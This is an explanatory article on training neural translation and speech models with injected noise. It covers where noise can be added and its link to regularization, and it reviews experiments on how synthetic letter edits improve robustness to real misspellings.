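# Training neural sequence models with added noise: when it improves robustness, how much to add, and where the benefit stops

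## What noise injection is and what problem it addresses

Noise injection means deliberately corrupting a neural network's training examples to make the network more robust, so that it keeps its quality when its input contains errors. The corruption can be a letter missing from a word or static mixed into a recording, and whoever trains the network chooses its kind and rate. In the most common form, the correct answer stays unchanged. For example, a translation model receives a damaged sentence and has to produce the translation of the undamaged one. Most training corpora contain few errors or none, but people who type on a phone or speak in a noisy room produce less clean input.

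### Models that turn one sequence into another

A sequence-to-sequence model reads one sequence, such as an English sentence or a stretch of sound, and produces another, one piece at a time. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built an influential early version from two recurrent networks, which work through a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward. The first network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into a list of numbers, or vector. From this vector the second network, the decoder, produces the translation word by word until it outputs a symbol that marks the end. At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary, given the vector *v* and the words so far, so that the probability of a whole translation is a product:

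p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(y_T | v, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Translation systems kept separate encoders and decoders when transformers replaced recurrent networks after 2017. Most large language models have no separate encoder and process the prompt and answer as one sequence, but they also generate their output piece by piece.

Such a model learns from pairs of sequences, such as the 12 million English sentences and their French translations that Sutskever and his co-authors used. Training adjusts the model to make the correct translation of each sentence more probable. During training, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes, the decoder receives the true translation up to the current word and has to predict the next one. Practitioners call this teacher forcing. In use there is no true translation, so the decoder has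 to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Because it never saw its own mistakes in training, it may handle them badly, a weakness known as exposure bias.

### What damaged input costs, and how to measure it

Small misspellings do disproportionate harm to a model. The 2014 system had a fixed list of 160,000 source words and replaced every other word with a single placeholder, so its encoder would have received the same symbol for "whle" as for any unlisted foreign surname. Later systems use a tokenizer, which splits text into smaller units, and some build words up from letters. According to *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019), neither approach removes the difficulty. A misspelt word tends to break into unfamiliar units, and an encoder that has learned to match particular runs of letters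 can produce a very different vector when one letter is missing.

BLEU has long been the usual measure of the loss in translation. It scores a translation from 0 to 100 according to the word sequences it shares with a human reference. Suppose the reference for "the whale sleeps" is "der Wal schläft" and a system writes "der Wal schwimmt" (the whale swims). Two of its three words and one of its two word pairs match. BLEU combines such fractions for sequences of one to four words over a whole test set, and lowers the score if the output is too short. Sutskever and his co-authors found that the best system of a 2014 competition scored 37.0 with their script and 35.8 on the competition's own site, so a one-point gap between two papers may only reflect different variants of BLEU.

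The effect of misspellings is far larger than that. Karpukhin and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer on clean text and tested it on misspellings taken from corrections in Wikipedia's edit histories. Errors like these, which people or upstream systems make, are called natural noise, while synthetic noise is generated by a program. The model scored 34.20 BLEU on clean input, 27.93 when about 10% of the words were misspelt, and 12.49 when 39% were. A year earlier, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) had reported similar failures on text that people read without trouble, in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*.

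The standard measure for speech recognition is word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The following pair is an example.

- Correct transcript: the whale sleeps under the ice
- Recognised: oh the wail sleeps under ice

The recogniser inserted "oh", substituted "wail" for "whale" and dropped the second "the". Three errors over six words give a WER of 50%. A lower WER is better, and insertions can push it above 100%.

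*Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, on 200 clean recordings and on the same recordings mixed with white noise (a steady hiss) at fixed signal-to-noise ratios. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Whisper Large-v3 had a word error rate (WER) of 4.21% on the clean recordings, 5.04% at 10 dB and 15.34% at 0 dB. The smaller Whisper-Small had a similar WER on the clean recordings, 4.72%, but reached 27.73% at 0 dB. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), a benchmark that pairs clean recordings with versions that have room echo, found that echo raised the WER of five Whisper models by between 2.31 and 15.50 percentage points, with the smallest increase in the largest model.

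BLEU gives no credit for a good translation that uses different words from the reference. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a neural network to predict how people would judge a translation. The network converts the source sentence, the system's output and the reference into vectors and bases its prediction on them. In one test, Rei and colleagues used pairs of English-to-German translations in which people had preferred one of the two. They report correlations of 0.427 for their best version and 0.248 for BLEU, which amount to picking the preferred translation in about 71% and 62% of the pairs, so COMET is better than BLEU but still some way from matching a human judge.

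A transcript with a lower word error rate (WER) can still produce a worse translation. In many speech translation systems, a recogniser writes a transcript and a second model translates it, so recognition errors carry over into the translation model's input. In *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025*, Koneru, Züfle and colleagues (2025) gave Tower 7B, a language model specialised in translation, both correct and machine-made transcripts of scientific talks. The COMET score for translation quality fell from 83.31 on the correct transcripts to 81.01 on Whisper's and 79.25 on those of Phi-4, a multimodal model from Microsoft. Yet Phi-4 had the lower WER on these talks, 9.71% against Whisper's 11.49%. The team suspects the cause is inconsistent punctuation and capitalisation, which affect the translation model but aren't counted in WER.

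Newer and larger models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open language models with a program that imitates typing errors on different languages' keyboards. With one typo per ten words, the instruction-tuned models' average scores across translation, reasoning and question answering fell by 3.7% to 9.9% relative to their scores on clean text. The largest models lost the least in the Gemma and OLMo families, but in the Qwen family the smallest and largest groups both lost 5.7%.

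### Four places where noise can enter

The pair "the whale sleeps" and "der Wal schläft" is enough to show where a developer can add noise during training.

| Place | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (clean training) | "the whale sleeps" | "der Wal schläft" |
| Input text | "the whle sleeps" | "der Wal schläft" |
| Vectors inside the model | "the whale sleeps", with small random numbers added to the vector for "whale" | "der Wal schläft" |
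| Decoder's record of its previous outputs | "the whale sleeps", and "der Wald" (the forest) as the words so far | "schläft" as the next word |
| Target | "the whale sleeps" | "der Wal schwimmt" |

One kind of noise alters the input text. Karpukhin and colleagues used four letter-level edits, which turn "whale" into "whle" (deletion), "wxhale" (insertion), "whalz" (substitution) or "wahle" (a swap of neighbouring letters). The equivalent in speech is static, background talk or echo in the recording.

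Noise can change the numbers in a word's vector by any amount, however small, whereas text can only change by whole characters. Developers usually draw the noise at random around zero, so that it doesn't shift the vector in any particular direction on average, and state its strength as a variance.

The last two places are easy to confuse because teacher forcing uses the reference translation both as the decoder's record of the preceding words and as the answer to predict. Noise in the record gives the decoder mistaken context, like the errors it might make in use, while still training it to predict the correct next word. Noise in the target changes the answer, so the model learns to produce a wrong word at some chosen rate. A script that corrupts the German half of a training file before training begins adds both kinds of noise, perhaps unintentionally.

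Researchers have also added noise to a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights), according to the survey *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (2024). *Introducing Noise in Decentralized Training of Neural Networks* (2018) cites an earlier study by An, which found that noise on the inputs affects only the smoothness of the function a network learns, while noise on the weights also penalises large weights and activations. Weight and gradient noise don't change the model's input, so they address a different problem from misspelt or misheard input.

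### Fresh noise and fixed copies

Training passes over the same corpus many times, and a developer can either corrupt the corpus once and store the result or draw new noise at every pass. Karpukhin and colleagues drew new noise at every pass, leaving each word clean with a probability of 60% and otherwise applying one of the four edits, each with a probability of 10%. Over ten passes, "whale" would on average appear six times intact and four times damaged, usually in four different ways. The chance that the model never saw it intact in this sentence would be about one in ten thousand. With a single stored copy corrupted at the same rate, that chance is 40%. In that case, the model would see the same misspelling ten times and could memorise it.

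Fresh noise is just as easy to apply to numerical data. *Predictions Based on Pixel Data* (2023) trains networks to forecast physical processes from images, drawing a new perturbation at each training step and comparing the network's forecast with the outcome for the unperturbed image. A stored noisy copy of the data is easier to inspect and share, but it gives the model much less variety over the same number of passes.

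### Deliberate, accidental and adversarial corruption

Large corpora contain accidental errors, such as typing mistakes and translations that belong to another sentence. *Navigating Noise* (2023) distinguishes this inherent noise from artificial noise, which researchers introduce on purpose. Developers tend to remove accidental errors because nobody controls how often they occur, and the target may be as faulty as the input. Koneru and colleagues ranked sentence pairs with a model that estimates translation quality and kept only the best 500,000 for further training of Tower 7B. In the same project, they also produced errors on purpose. They turned written text into synthetic speech, had several speech recognisers transcribe it, and trained a language model to recover the original text from the flawed transcripts. Unlike the translations in a noisy corpus, this target was known to be correct.

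But accidental errors in training text may sometimes help a model. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested handled realistic typos better than random ones, possibly because their pretraining text already contained real typos.

Adversarial training is more closely related to noise injection. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail, and adversarial training adds such examples to the training data. Noise injection perturbs inputs at random, whereas an adversary searches for the perturbation that does the most harm. A random deletion could remove any letter of "whale", but an adversary would try deleting each one and might choose the "h", because "wale" is a real word with another meaning. This search takes extra computation, and the more precise "white-box" methods need access to the model's parameters. Researchers use the term "adversarial training" loosely. Belinkov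 and Bisk, for example, describe training on noisy text as a form of it, although they chose their errors without using the model's gradients.

### Early history

Training with added noise is nearly three decades older than neural sequence-to-sequence models. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) credits Plaut and colleagues in 1986 and Sietsma and Dow in 1988 with early experiments in which noisy training signals improved results on new data. In 1992 Holmström and Koistinen published a study of additive noise in back-propagation, the procedure that trains a network by tracing its errors backwards through its layers. Matsuoka studied noise in the inputs that same year. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014) recounts that both Matsuoka and Bishop suggested such noise might act as a regularizer, something that favours simpler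 or smoother solutions over a closer fit to the training data. Bishop gave the connection a mathematical form in 1995. This work concerned numerical inputs, which can be changed by adding a little noise. Text required operations on characters and words instead, which translation researchers took up in earnest only around 2017.

### The decisions to make

Training a model with noise involves several interdependent choices: the kind of noise, how much to add, where in the model to add it, when to add it, and how to test whether it worked. The errors a model will meet at test time are often unknown, but when they are known, an obvious choice is matched noise, which is noise of the same kind and amount. A higher noise rate prepares the model for worse input, but at some point it threatens trainability, the model's ability to learn the task at all from the corrupted examples. Karpukhin and colleagues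 used four kinds of random letter edits, applied to about 40% of words in the source text only and generated afresh at each pass. They reserved real misspellings for testing and also scored the model on clean text, because a good result on its training noise would not have shown whether it could read what people actually type.

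## Why noise in the input can make a model more robust

A model can give the same answer to many slightly different versions of an example only if small changes in its input cause little change in its output. For numerical inputs, Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that training with a small amount of noise amounts to training on clean data with an added penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input. Penalties on the size of a function's derivatives are called Tikhonov regularization.

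### Bishop's derivation

Take a network with a single output y(x), where x is a list of numbers, and a target t. The residual r = t − y(x) is the amount by which the network misses the target, and the loss is r². Training now adds to x a random vector ξ, whose components are independent and have mean zero and variance s². If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives the output at the shifted input:

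y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ yᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢ ξⱼ yᵢⱼ

Here yᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to the i-th input, and yᵢⱼ are the second derivatives. Inserting this into the squared error and keeping terms up to the second order in the noise gives:

(t − y(x + ξ))² ≈ r² − 2r Σᵢ ξᵢ yᵢ + (Σᵢ ξᵢ yᵢ)² − r Σᵢⱼ ξᵢ ξⱼ yᵢⱼ

The next step is to average over the noise. Each ξᵢ is zero on average, so the second term disappears. The product ξᵢξⱼ averages s² when i and j are the same and zero otherwise, which leaves:

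expected loss ≈ r² + s² Σᵢ yᵢ² − s² r Σᵢ yᵢᵢ

The first term is the clean loss. The second is s² times the squared length of the gradient, which is also the variance that the noise causes in the network's output. The third involves the curvature of the function and can be positive or negative. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ in the curvature term, but the expansion doesn't produce one, and Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, give the term without it.)

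Bishop's main contribution was to show that the curvature term can be dropped when the noise is small, the network is flexible and there is a lot of data. The clean loss is then lowest when the output at each input equals the average target for that input, so the average residual is zero even if individual targets lie far from the output. Small noise moves this minimum only by an amount proportional to s². The curvature term already contains a factor of s², so what remains of it is of order s⁴, which is negligible and leaves only the penalty on sensitivity.

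This argument fails if the network is too small to reach the average target. Rifai and colleagues warn that when a network's predictions are too high or too low on average, the curvature term can reward sharp bends in the function instead of smoothing it.

### A line with slope 2

The effect is easy to calculate for a model with one weight. Suppose the target is always twice the input, t = 2x, the average of x² is 1, and the model is a straight line y = wx. The gradient is w everywhere and there is no curvature, so the formula is exact for noise of any strength:

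expected loss = (2 − w)² + s²w²

This is lowest at w = 2/(1 + s²), so the fitted slope is 1.98 when the noise has a standard deviation s of 0.1, 1.6 when s is 0.5 and 1.0 when s is 1. Linear regression with a penalty on squared weights is known as ridge regression. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, confirm that adding input noise is exactly equivalent to this penalty for linear regression with any number of inputs.

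A flatter line makes sense when the input is unreliable. If the true inputs cluster around zero, a noisy reading of 1.5 more likely came from a smaller value than from a larger one, so a prediction below 3 is better on average.

The table gives the mean squared error of four such lines on clean and noisy test inputs. Noise levels are standard deviations.

| Training noise | Fitted slope | Clean test input | Test noise 0.5 | Test noise 1 |
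|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.0004 | 0.98 | 3.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

In every column, the error is lowest where the training noise equals the test noise. Too much training noise can also be worse than none. At a test noise of 0.5, the line trained with noise of 1 has an error of 1.25, compared with 1.00 for the line trained on clean data.

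### Why matched noise should be best

The same holds for models of any shape. With unlimited data, training on a certain kind and amount of noise minimises the average loss under that noise. If the test input contains the same noise, this average is also the test error, so no other training noise can make the test error lower. This is guaranteed only if training finds the minimum and the test uses the same loss as training. Translation systems meet neither condition fully, because training is imperfect and BLEU is not the training loss. In their experiments, Sperber and others did find departures from the matched-noise prediction.

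Clean training data matches clean test input, so with unlimited data, adding noise during training cannot improve accuracy on clean input. In the linear example, any amount of noise reduces it.

An example in *Induced Model Matching* (2024) shows that this drawback also arises in language models. It uses a language of two words, in which the next word depends on the previous two. After one pair, a certain word follows with a probability of 99%. Averaged over all pairs with the same second word, its probability is only 57%. Suppose that in a fifth of cases, training replaces the first word of the pair with one drawn at random from all the pairs in this group. However much data it has, the best possible model under this noise then assigns the word a probability of 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 57%, or about 91%, instead of 99%.

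### Why noise can help on clean input when data are limited

Real training sets are finite, and a model can fit their accidental features. Suppose the targets in the linear example scatter around 2x with a variance of 4, and there are only ten training examples. The slope fitted without input noise is right on average, but it varies between sets of ten examples with a variance of 4/10 = 0.4. This is also the expected error on clean inputs, apart from the scatter that no model can predict.

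Training with enough fresh noise divides the fitted slope by 1 + s², which makes it too low on average but less variable. The best noise variance is 0.1, which reduces the expected error from 0.40 to 0.36. With 1,000 examples, the fitted slope has a variance of only 0.004, and the same noise would raise the error from 0.004 to 0.036. Noise that helps on a small corpus can therefore hurt on a large one. When the test input is also noisy, both reasons for a flatter line apply, so the best training noise is slightly more than the test noise. With ten examples and a test noise of 0.5, it is about 0.61.

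Experiments on images show a similar benefit. Rifai and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on clean images. Adding Gaussian noise during training reduced the error rate from 1.82% to 1.33%. The best standard deviation was 0.1, for pixel values between 0 and 1. As Bishop's theory predicts, an explicit penalty on the gradient had almost the same effect without any noise, giving an error rate of 1.31%. An ordinary penalty on squared weights reduced the error rate only to 1.66%.

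Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, mathematically analysed training on limited data for a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. They gave the network several noisy copies of each example. As the number of copies grows, training becomes equivalent to a weighted form of ridge regression.

Without noise, such a network does worst on new data when it has about one adjustable weight per training example, just enough to fit every example exactly. With several noisy copies of each example, the network needs correspondingly more weights to fit them all, so its error peaks at that larger size. Networks below that size do better than they would without noise. The calculation relies on a conjecture that Dhifallah and Lu checked by simulation but didn't prove.

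### Probabilities and deep networks

Most sequence models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct answer. The simplest model trained in this way is logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of one of two classes. For small noise, Wager and colleagues obtain this penalty:

½ s² × (sum of squared weights) × (sum of p(1 − p) over the training examples)

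The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.01 for one of 99%, so the first adds about 25 times as much to the penalty. Training with noise therefore favours confident predictions as well as small weights. The correct labels don't appear in the formula, so the penalty is the same whether the confident predictions are right or wrong. This let Wager and colleagues estimate a similar penalty from unlabelled film reviews, which improved their classifier. The formula is an approximation that overstates the true penalty for predictions near 50% and understates it for very confident ones.

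They also studied dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero and so resembles deleting words more than Gaussian noise does. If each input records whether a certain word occurs in a document, dropout has no effect on absent words. A rare but informative word can therefore keep a large weight, because that weight adds to the penalty only in the few documents that contain the word.

To test this, Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 useful inputs, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. On test examples with at least one active useful input, dropout was 73% accurate, compared with 66% for a penalty on squared weights. Over all test examples, the difference was small, 55% against 53%. So even when the test input is clean, the benefit of noise depends on whether the type of noise suits the data.

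Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to deep networks with Gaussian noise in the input and every hidden layer. For squared error, the main part of the penalty is a sum over these layers:

½ Σₖ sₖ² × (squared size of the derivatives of the output with respect to layer k)

For classification, each squared derivative is also multiplied by p(1 − p), as in the logistic case. The penalty is larger for functions that change rapidly with the input. It restricts the later layers most, because noise added at any earlier point passes through them and their derivatives therefore enter the sum many times.

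There is also a remainder made up of higher derivatives. Camuto and colleagues measured it in six-layer networks with noise variances from 0.1 to 4. It was smaller than the main penalty both before training and during the first 100 steps. Test loss developed similarly when they trained networks with the penalty instead of noise. These were fairly small networks for images and numerical data, so the results support the theory for deep models in general but don't show how accurate it is for a translation model.

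### Words instead of numbers

The penalty can also replace the noise. Bishop argued in a companion report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), that explicit regularization should be preferred for most practical applications. But the penalty requires derivatives with respect to the input, which don't exist for text because text changes only by whole characters.

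Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, found a link between noise and regularization that applies to words. Older language models estimated the probability of a word by counting how often it followed the previous word in a corpus. This gave pairs that never occurred a probability of zero, so researchers smoothed the estimates, for example by mixing in each word's overall frequency.

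Random replacement of words has the same effect on average. Suppose that training replaces the previous word with probability γ, drawing the replacement according to how frequent each word is in the corpus. Counting pairs in the noisy text then gives:

p(next | previous, with noise) = (1 − γ) × p(next | previous) + γ × p(next)

The second part is the overall frequency of the next word, because a random previous word contains no information about what follows. If "sleeps" never follows "whale" in the corpus but makes up one word in 1,000, a γ of 10% raises its estimated probability after "whale" from zero to one in 10,000. Replacing words with a blank symbol has a related effect, since the model has to predict from the remaining context. Neural networks don't store counts, but training maximises the same likelihood, so noise pulls their predictions towards the same mixture.

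Xie and colleagues also used the comparison with smoothing to design better noise. Their method is more likely to replace a word that many different words can follow. It seldom replaces "Humpty", which is almost always followed by "Dumpty". It also seldom chooses "Francisco" as a replacement, because this word is common but rarely occurs without "San" before it. These rules imitate Kneser-Ney smoothing, one of the most effective ways to smooth word counts.

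The team tested the method on a recurrent English-to-German translation model with about 190,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. Simple replacement raised the BLEU score from 24.6 to 25.5, and the improved version raised it to 26.0. They added no noise to the test text, so training with noise can help on ordinary input when data are limited. Adding noise only to the English source raised the score to just 24.8, so most of the gain came from noise on the German side.

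*Induced Model Matching* disputes how widely the explanation applies. For noise in the context words, the simple formula holds only if the replacement rate is constant and the replacements follow the overall word frequencies. The improved version breaks both conditions, and its context noise doesn't reproduce Kneser-Ney smoothing. The comparison works better when noise alters only the word to be predicted. *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) instead explains word noise as approximate Bayesian inference and connects it to dropout. The gains Xie and colleagues measured don't depend on which explanation is correct.

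When a model is given a misspelled word, its best prediction is an average over the clean words that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a corpus contains "whale" 1,000 times and "wale" once, and training deletes one random letter from 10% of words, as Karpukhin and colleagues did. One in five deletions in "whale" removes the "h", so each training pass contains about 20 instances of "wale" that should read "whale", and at most one genuine "wale". Unless the context shows which word was meant, the model will do best to translate "wale" as "whale", and it will then get the genuine word wrong. "Whle" creates no such conflict because it isn't a word, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn to translate it correctly without losing accuracy on clean text. How much accuracy on clean text is lost to noise should therefore depend largely on how often the damaged forms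 coincide with real words.

### Average and worst cases

Training on random noise reduces the average loss over many perturbations. It gives much less protection against adversarial examples, especially when the input has many dimensions.

A linear classifier can usually withstand random noise much larger than the perturbation an adversary needs to cause an error. If it has 10,000 inputs, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each input has a typical length of 0.5 × √10,000 = 50. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary between two classes affects the classification, and this part has a standard deviation of 0.5. For an example whose distance from the boundary, or margin, is 1, the noise causes an error only if this part exceeds two standard deviations towards the boundary, which happens in 2.3% of cases. An adversary who knows that direction needs a perturbation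 only slightly longer than 1, about one-fiftieth the length of the random noise.

Random and adversarial noise differ in a similar way in text. If only one of 60 possible deletions changes the meaning of a sentence, random noise produces that deletion once in 60 attempts on average, while an adversary chooses it every time.

Randomized smoothing, which adds noise during prediction as well, can guarantee that small perturbations won't change the result. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s and a noisy copy receives the winning label with probability p above 50%, no perturbation shorter than s × z can change the result. Here z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For the classifier above, s is 0.5, p is 97.7% and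 z is 2, so the guaranteed distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the margin.

This guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so a model that trains with noise but then predicts in the ordinary way, from a single input, doesn't have it. It covers only changes whose straight-line length is below the limit, and the formula doesn't apply directly to inserted or deleted letters. Because p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high confidence but not with certainty.

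### Large noise, changed meanings and the course of training

Bishop's formula applies to small noise. With larger noise, the higher-order terms that the Taylor expansion leaves out can matter, and the network's slope at the original input is a poor guide to its output further away. Rifai and colleagues point out that a function can be flat at a training example and still change abruptly just beside it. Impulse noise, which Wiemann and others have studied, replaces some values entirely, so the small-noise theory doesn't cover it even when it affects few values.

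The derivation also assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes. This is reasonable for a slight hiss in a recording, but an edit to text can change the meaning. Deleting "not" from "the whale is not asleep" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, while the training target still contains the negation. The model then learns to insert a negation into some translations of "the whale is asleep". Matched noise doesn't fix this, because the damaged input no longer shows whether the original contained "not".

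Finally, the theory compares the functions that a network could learn but doesn't describe how training reaches them. Ginsburg (2020) studied this in *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, using very simple networks that multiply their input by several weights in turn. If the correct slope is 1, a network with two weights can reach it with weights of 1 and 1 or of 10 and 0.1. Both pairs compute the same function, so Bishop's penalty is the same. But the loss is about 50 times as sharply curved near 10 and 0.1, which makes training less stable there.

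Ginsburg found that training with noise has two phases. In the first, the loss falls until the weights are close to a solution. In the second, the noise keeps the weights moving. With suitable step sizes, this movement makes the two weights more similar in size, which leads them to a flatter region of the loss. He leaves open whether flat solutions do better on new data.

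## Choosing the kind of noise for text

A program can misspell a whole corpus in minutes, whereas collections of real misspellings are small and exist for only a few languages. So developers would like to train a model on synthetic errors and have it handle real ones. The first experiments suggested that this wouldn't work. Later experiments with different synthetic errors had some success against real misspellings, but much less against slang and other deliberate nonstandard spellings.

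### Noise that helped only against itself

Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, tested three kinds of synthetic noise: swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with random characters, and scrambling all the letters of a word except the first and last. Their first task was morphological tagging, in which a model labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features. A tagger trained on clean English labelled about 95% of words correctly in clean text and about 80% in noisy text. Training on noise brought accuracy back above 90% when the test noise matched the training noise.

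Training on one kind of noise did not always improve accuracy on another. Training on swapped letters raised accuracy on scrambled words by about ten percentage points, probably because scrambled words often contain swapped letters. However, it slightly lowered accuracy on words with replaced letters. Training on replaced letters improved accuracy on both swaps and scrambled words.

For German-to-English translation, Heigold and colleagues continued training finished models on a mixture of clean sentences and all three kinds of noise. A model that read its input letter by letter improved from 25.0 to 29.2 BLEU on text with swapped letters and from 21.7 to 27.1 on text with replaced letters, while its score on clean text hardly changed (30.7 to 30.6). A model that read larger word fragments lost more on clean text, falling from 31.6 to 30.4. They didn't test real misspellings, and they warned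 that their results rested on a few idealised kinds of noise.

Belinkov and Bisk added this test a year later. They collected lists of words and their recorded misspellings, then replaced every listed word in the corpus with one of its misspellings. Their synthetic noise included fully scrambled words and keyboard errors, which replace one letter in each word with one from a neighbouring key. The table gives BLEU scores for a German-to-English model that builds word vectors from letters.

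| Training noise | Clean test | Scrambled test | Keyboard test | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.79 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Scrambled | 33.65 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard | 32.87 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Real misspellings | 25.79 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| All three | 31.29 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

The model trained on scrambled words translated them almost as well as the clean model translated clean text, and training on keyboard errors was just as effective against keyboard errors. But neither kind of training raised the score on real misspellings by as much as half a point, and training on both kinds of noise together reached only 15.59.

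Belinkov and Bisk replaced each word that had a listed misspelling wherever it occurred, so the model never saw its correct spelling in a source sentence. This is probably why training on real misspellings lowered the score on clean text by nine points. Mixing in the other kinds of noise removed most of this loss.

The score of 34.59 on real misspellings is also less impressive than it looks, because the test errors came from the same list as the training errors. The German list covered only 1,344 words, with about 2.5 misspellings each. Misspellings from the list replaced 37% of the 4 million words in the training corpus, so each one occurred about 440 times on average. The model could therefore learn many of the test errors as if they were extra vocabulary.

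Karpukhin and colleagues later avoided this overlap by training on one part of a list of real misspellings and testing on the other. They found that the model behaved much like one trained without noise, but they don't give the scores. They suggest that the real misspellings may have had too little variety for the model to learn anything general.

### Random letter edits against real misspellings

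None of the synthetic noise in the two early studies changed the length of a word, but real misspellings often do. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 German errors by hand and found that 32% were omitted letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". Another 34% reflected pronunciation, and some of these also shortened the word, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem".

Karpukhin and colleagues applied noise to about 40% of words, including random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps. Their model was a transformer whose encoder builds each word's vector from its letters using a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the word. They trained it to translate German, French and Czech into English on the IWSLT 2016 benchmark, with about 200,000 sentence pairs per language. The test misspellings came from Wikipedia corrections for German and French, and from corrected essays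 for Czech.

| Misspelt words in the test text | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, training with noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |

At the highest error rate, misspellings lowered the clean-trained model's score by 21.71 points, and training with noise recovered 10.85 points (50%) of that loss. It recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech. On clean text, training with noise raised the French model's score by 0.33 points and lowered the Czech model's by 0.39. Training with random edits therefore helps a model handle real misspellings, but at least half of the loss remained in all three languages.

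The benefit also depends on how many errors the input contains. In German, training with noise made results slightly worse on clean text and slightly better when 2.4% of words were misspelt, so it broke even at roughly 2%. In Czech, the model trained with noise was still marginally worse when 1.6% of words were misspelt.

Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020), in *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, object that these training sets were small and that a model's behaviour can change with the amount of data. They used the larger WMT-14 corpus and several extensions of ordinary noise training, and report no loss of quality with up to 10% of words misspelt. However, they took both the training and test errors from published lists of real misspellings. As with the German list above, the model may have already seen many of the test errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether synthetic noise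 works equally well on a large corpus.

### Which letter edits matter

Karpukhin and colleagues also trained German models with only one kind of edit, and with one kind left out of the mix at a time. The table shows the effect on BLEU at the highest rate of real misspellings. The first column compares each model with the one trained on clean text (12.49), and the second with the one trained on all four edits (23.34).

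| Edit | Used alone | Removed from the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +4.90 | −8.38 |
| Insertion | +2.51 | −4.53 |
| Substitution | −0.50 | −3.11 |
| Swap | +1.55 | −0.27 |

Deletion had the largest effect by both measures, followed by insertion, and the team observed the same trend in French and Czech. This may explain why the earlier studies failed, since Belinkov and Bisk used neither deletion nor insertion. The mix without deletion scored 14.96, less than deletion alone scored with far fewer damaged words, so the amount of noise can't account for the difference.

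Substitution seems useless on its own but valuable in combination, while swaps help a little alone but add almost nothing to the other three edits. Testing each edit alone can therefore be a misleading way to choose a mix. Karpukhin and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that deletion and insertion matter so much because they change the usual distances between letters. Deleting the "a" from "whale", for example, puts the "l" directly after the "h". To handle both spellings, a convolutional encoder has to depend less on exact positions. A substitution such as "whalz" leaves every other letter in place, so it doesn't train this ability. The team didn't test the conjecture directly, and it may not hold for models that use a tokenizer.

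A simpler explanation is that noise helps when it resembles real errors. For each language, the team calculated the share of real misspellings that a single edit could have produced.

| Language | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution | Swap | BLEU loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16.6% | 26.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 50% |
| French | 11.8% | 11.4% | 9.7% | 2.6% | 28% |
| Czech | 6.6% | 6.1% | 41.7% | 0.4% | 21% |

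German, where single edits account for about two thirds of the errors, also benefited most. Czech has a larger share of single edits than French but benefited less. Most of the Czech single edits are substitutions, and random substitutions rarely imitate real ones because Czech learners confuse particular pairs of letters, such as "z" and "s". If substitutions are left out, the three languages rank in the same order by share of single edits as by gain.

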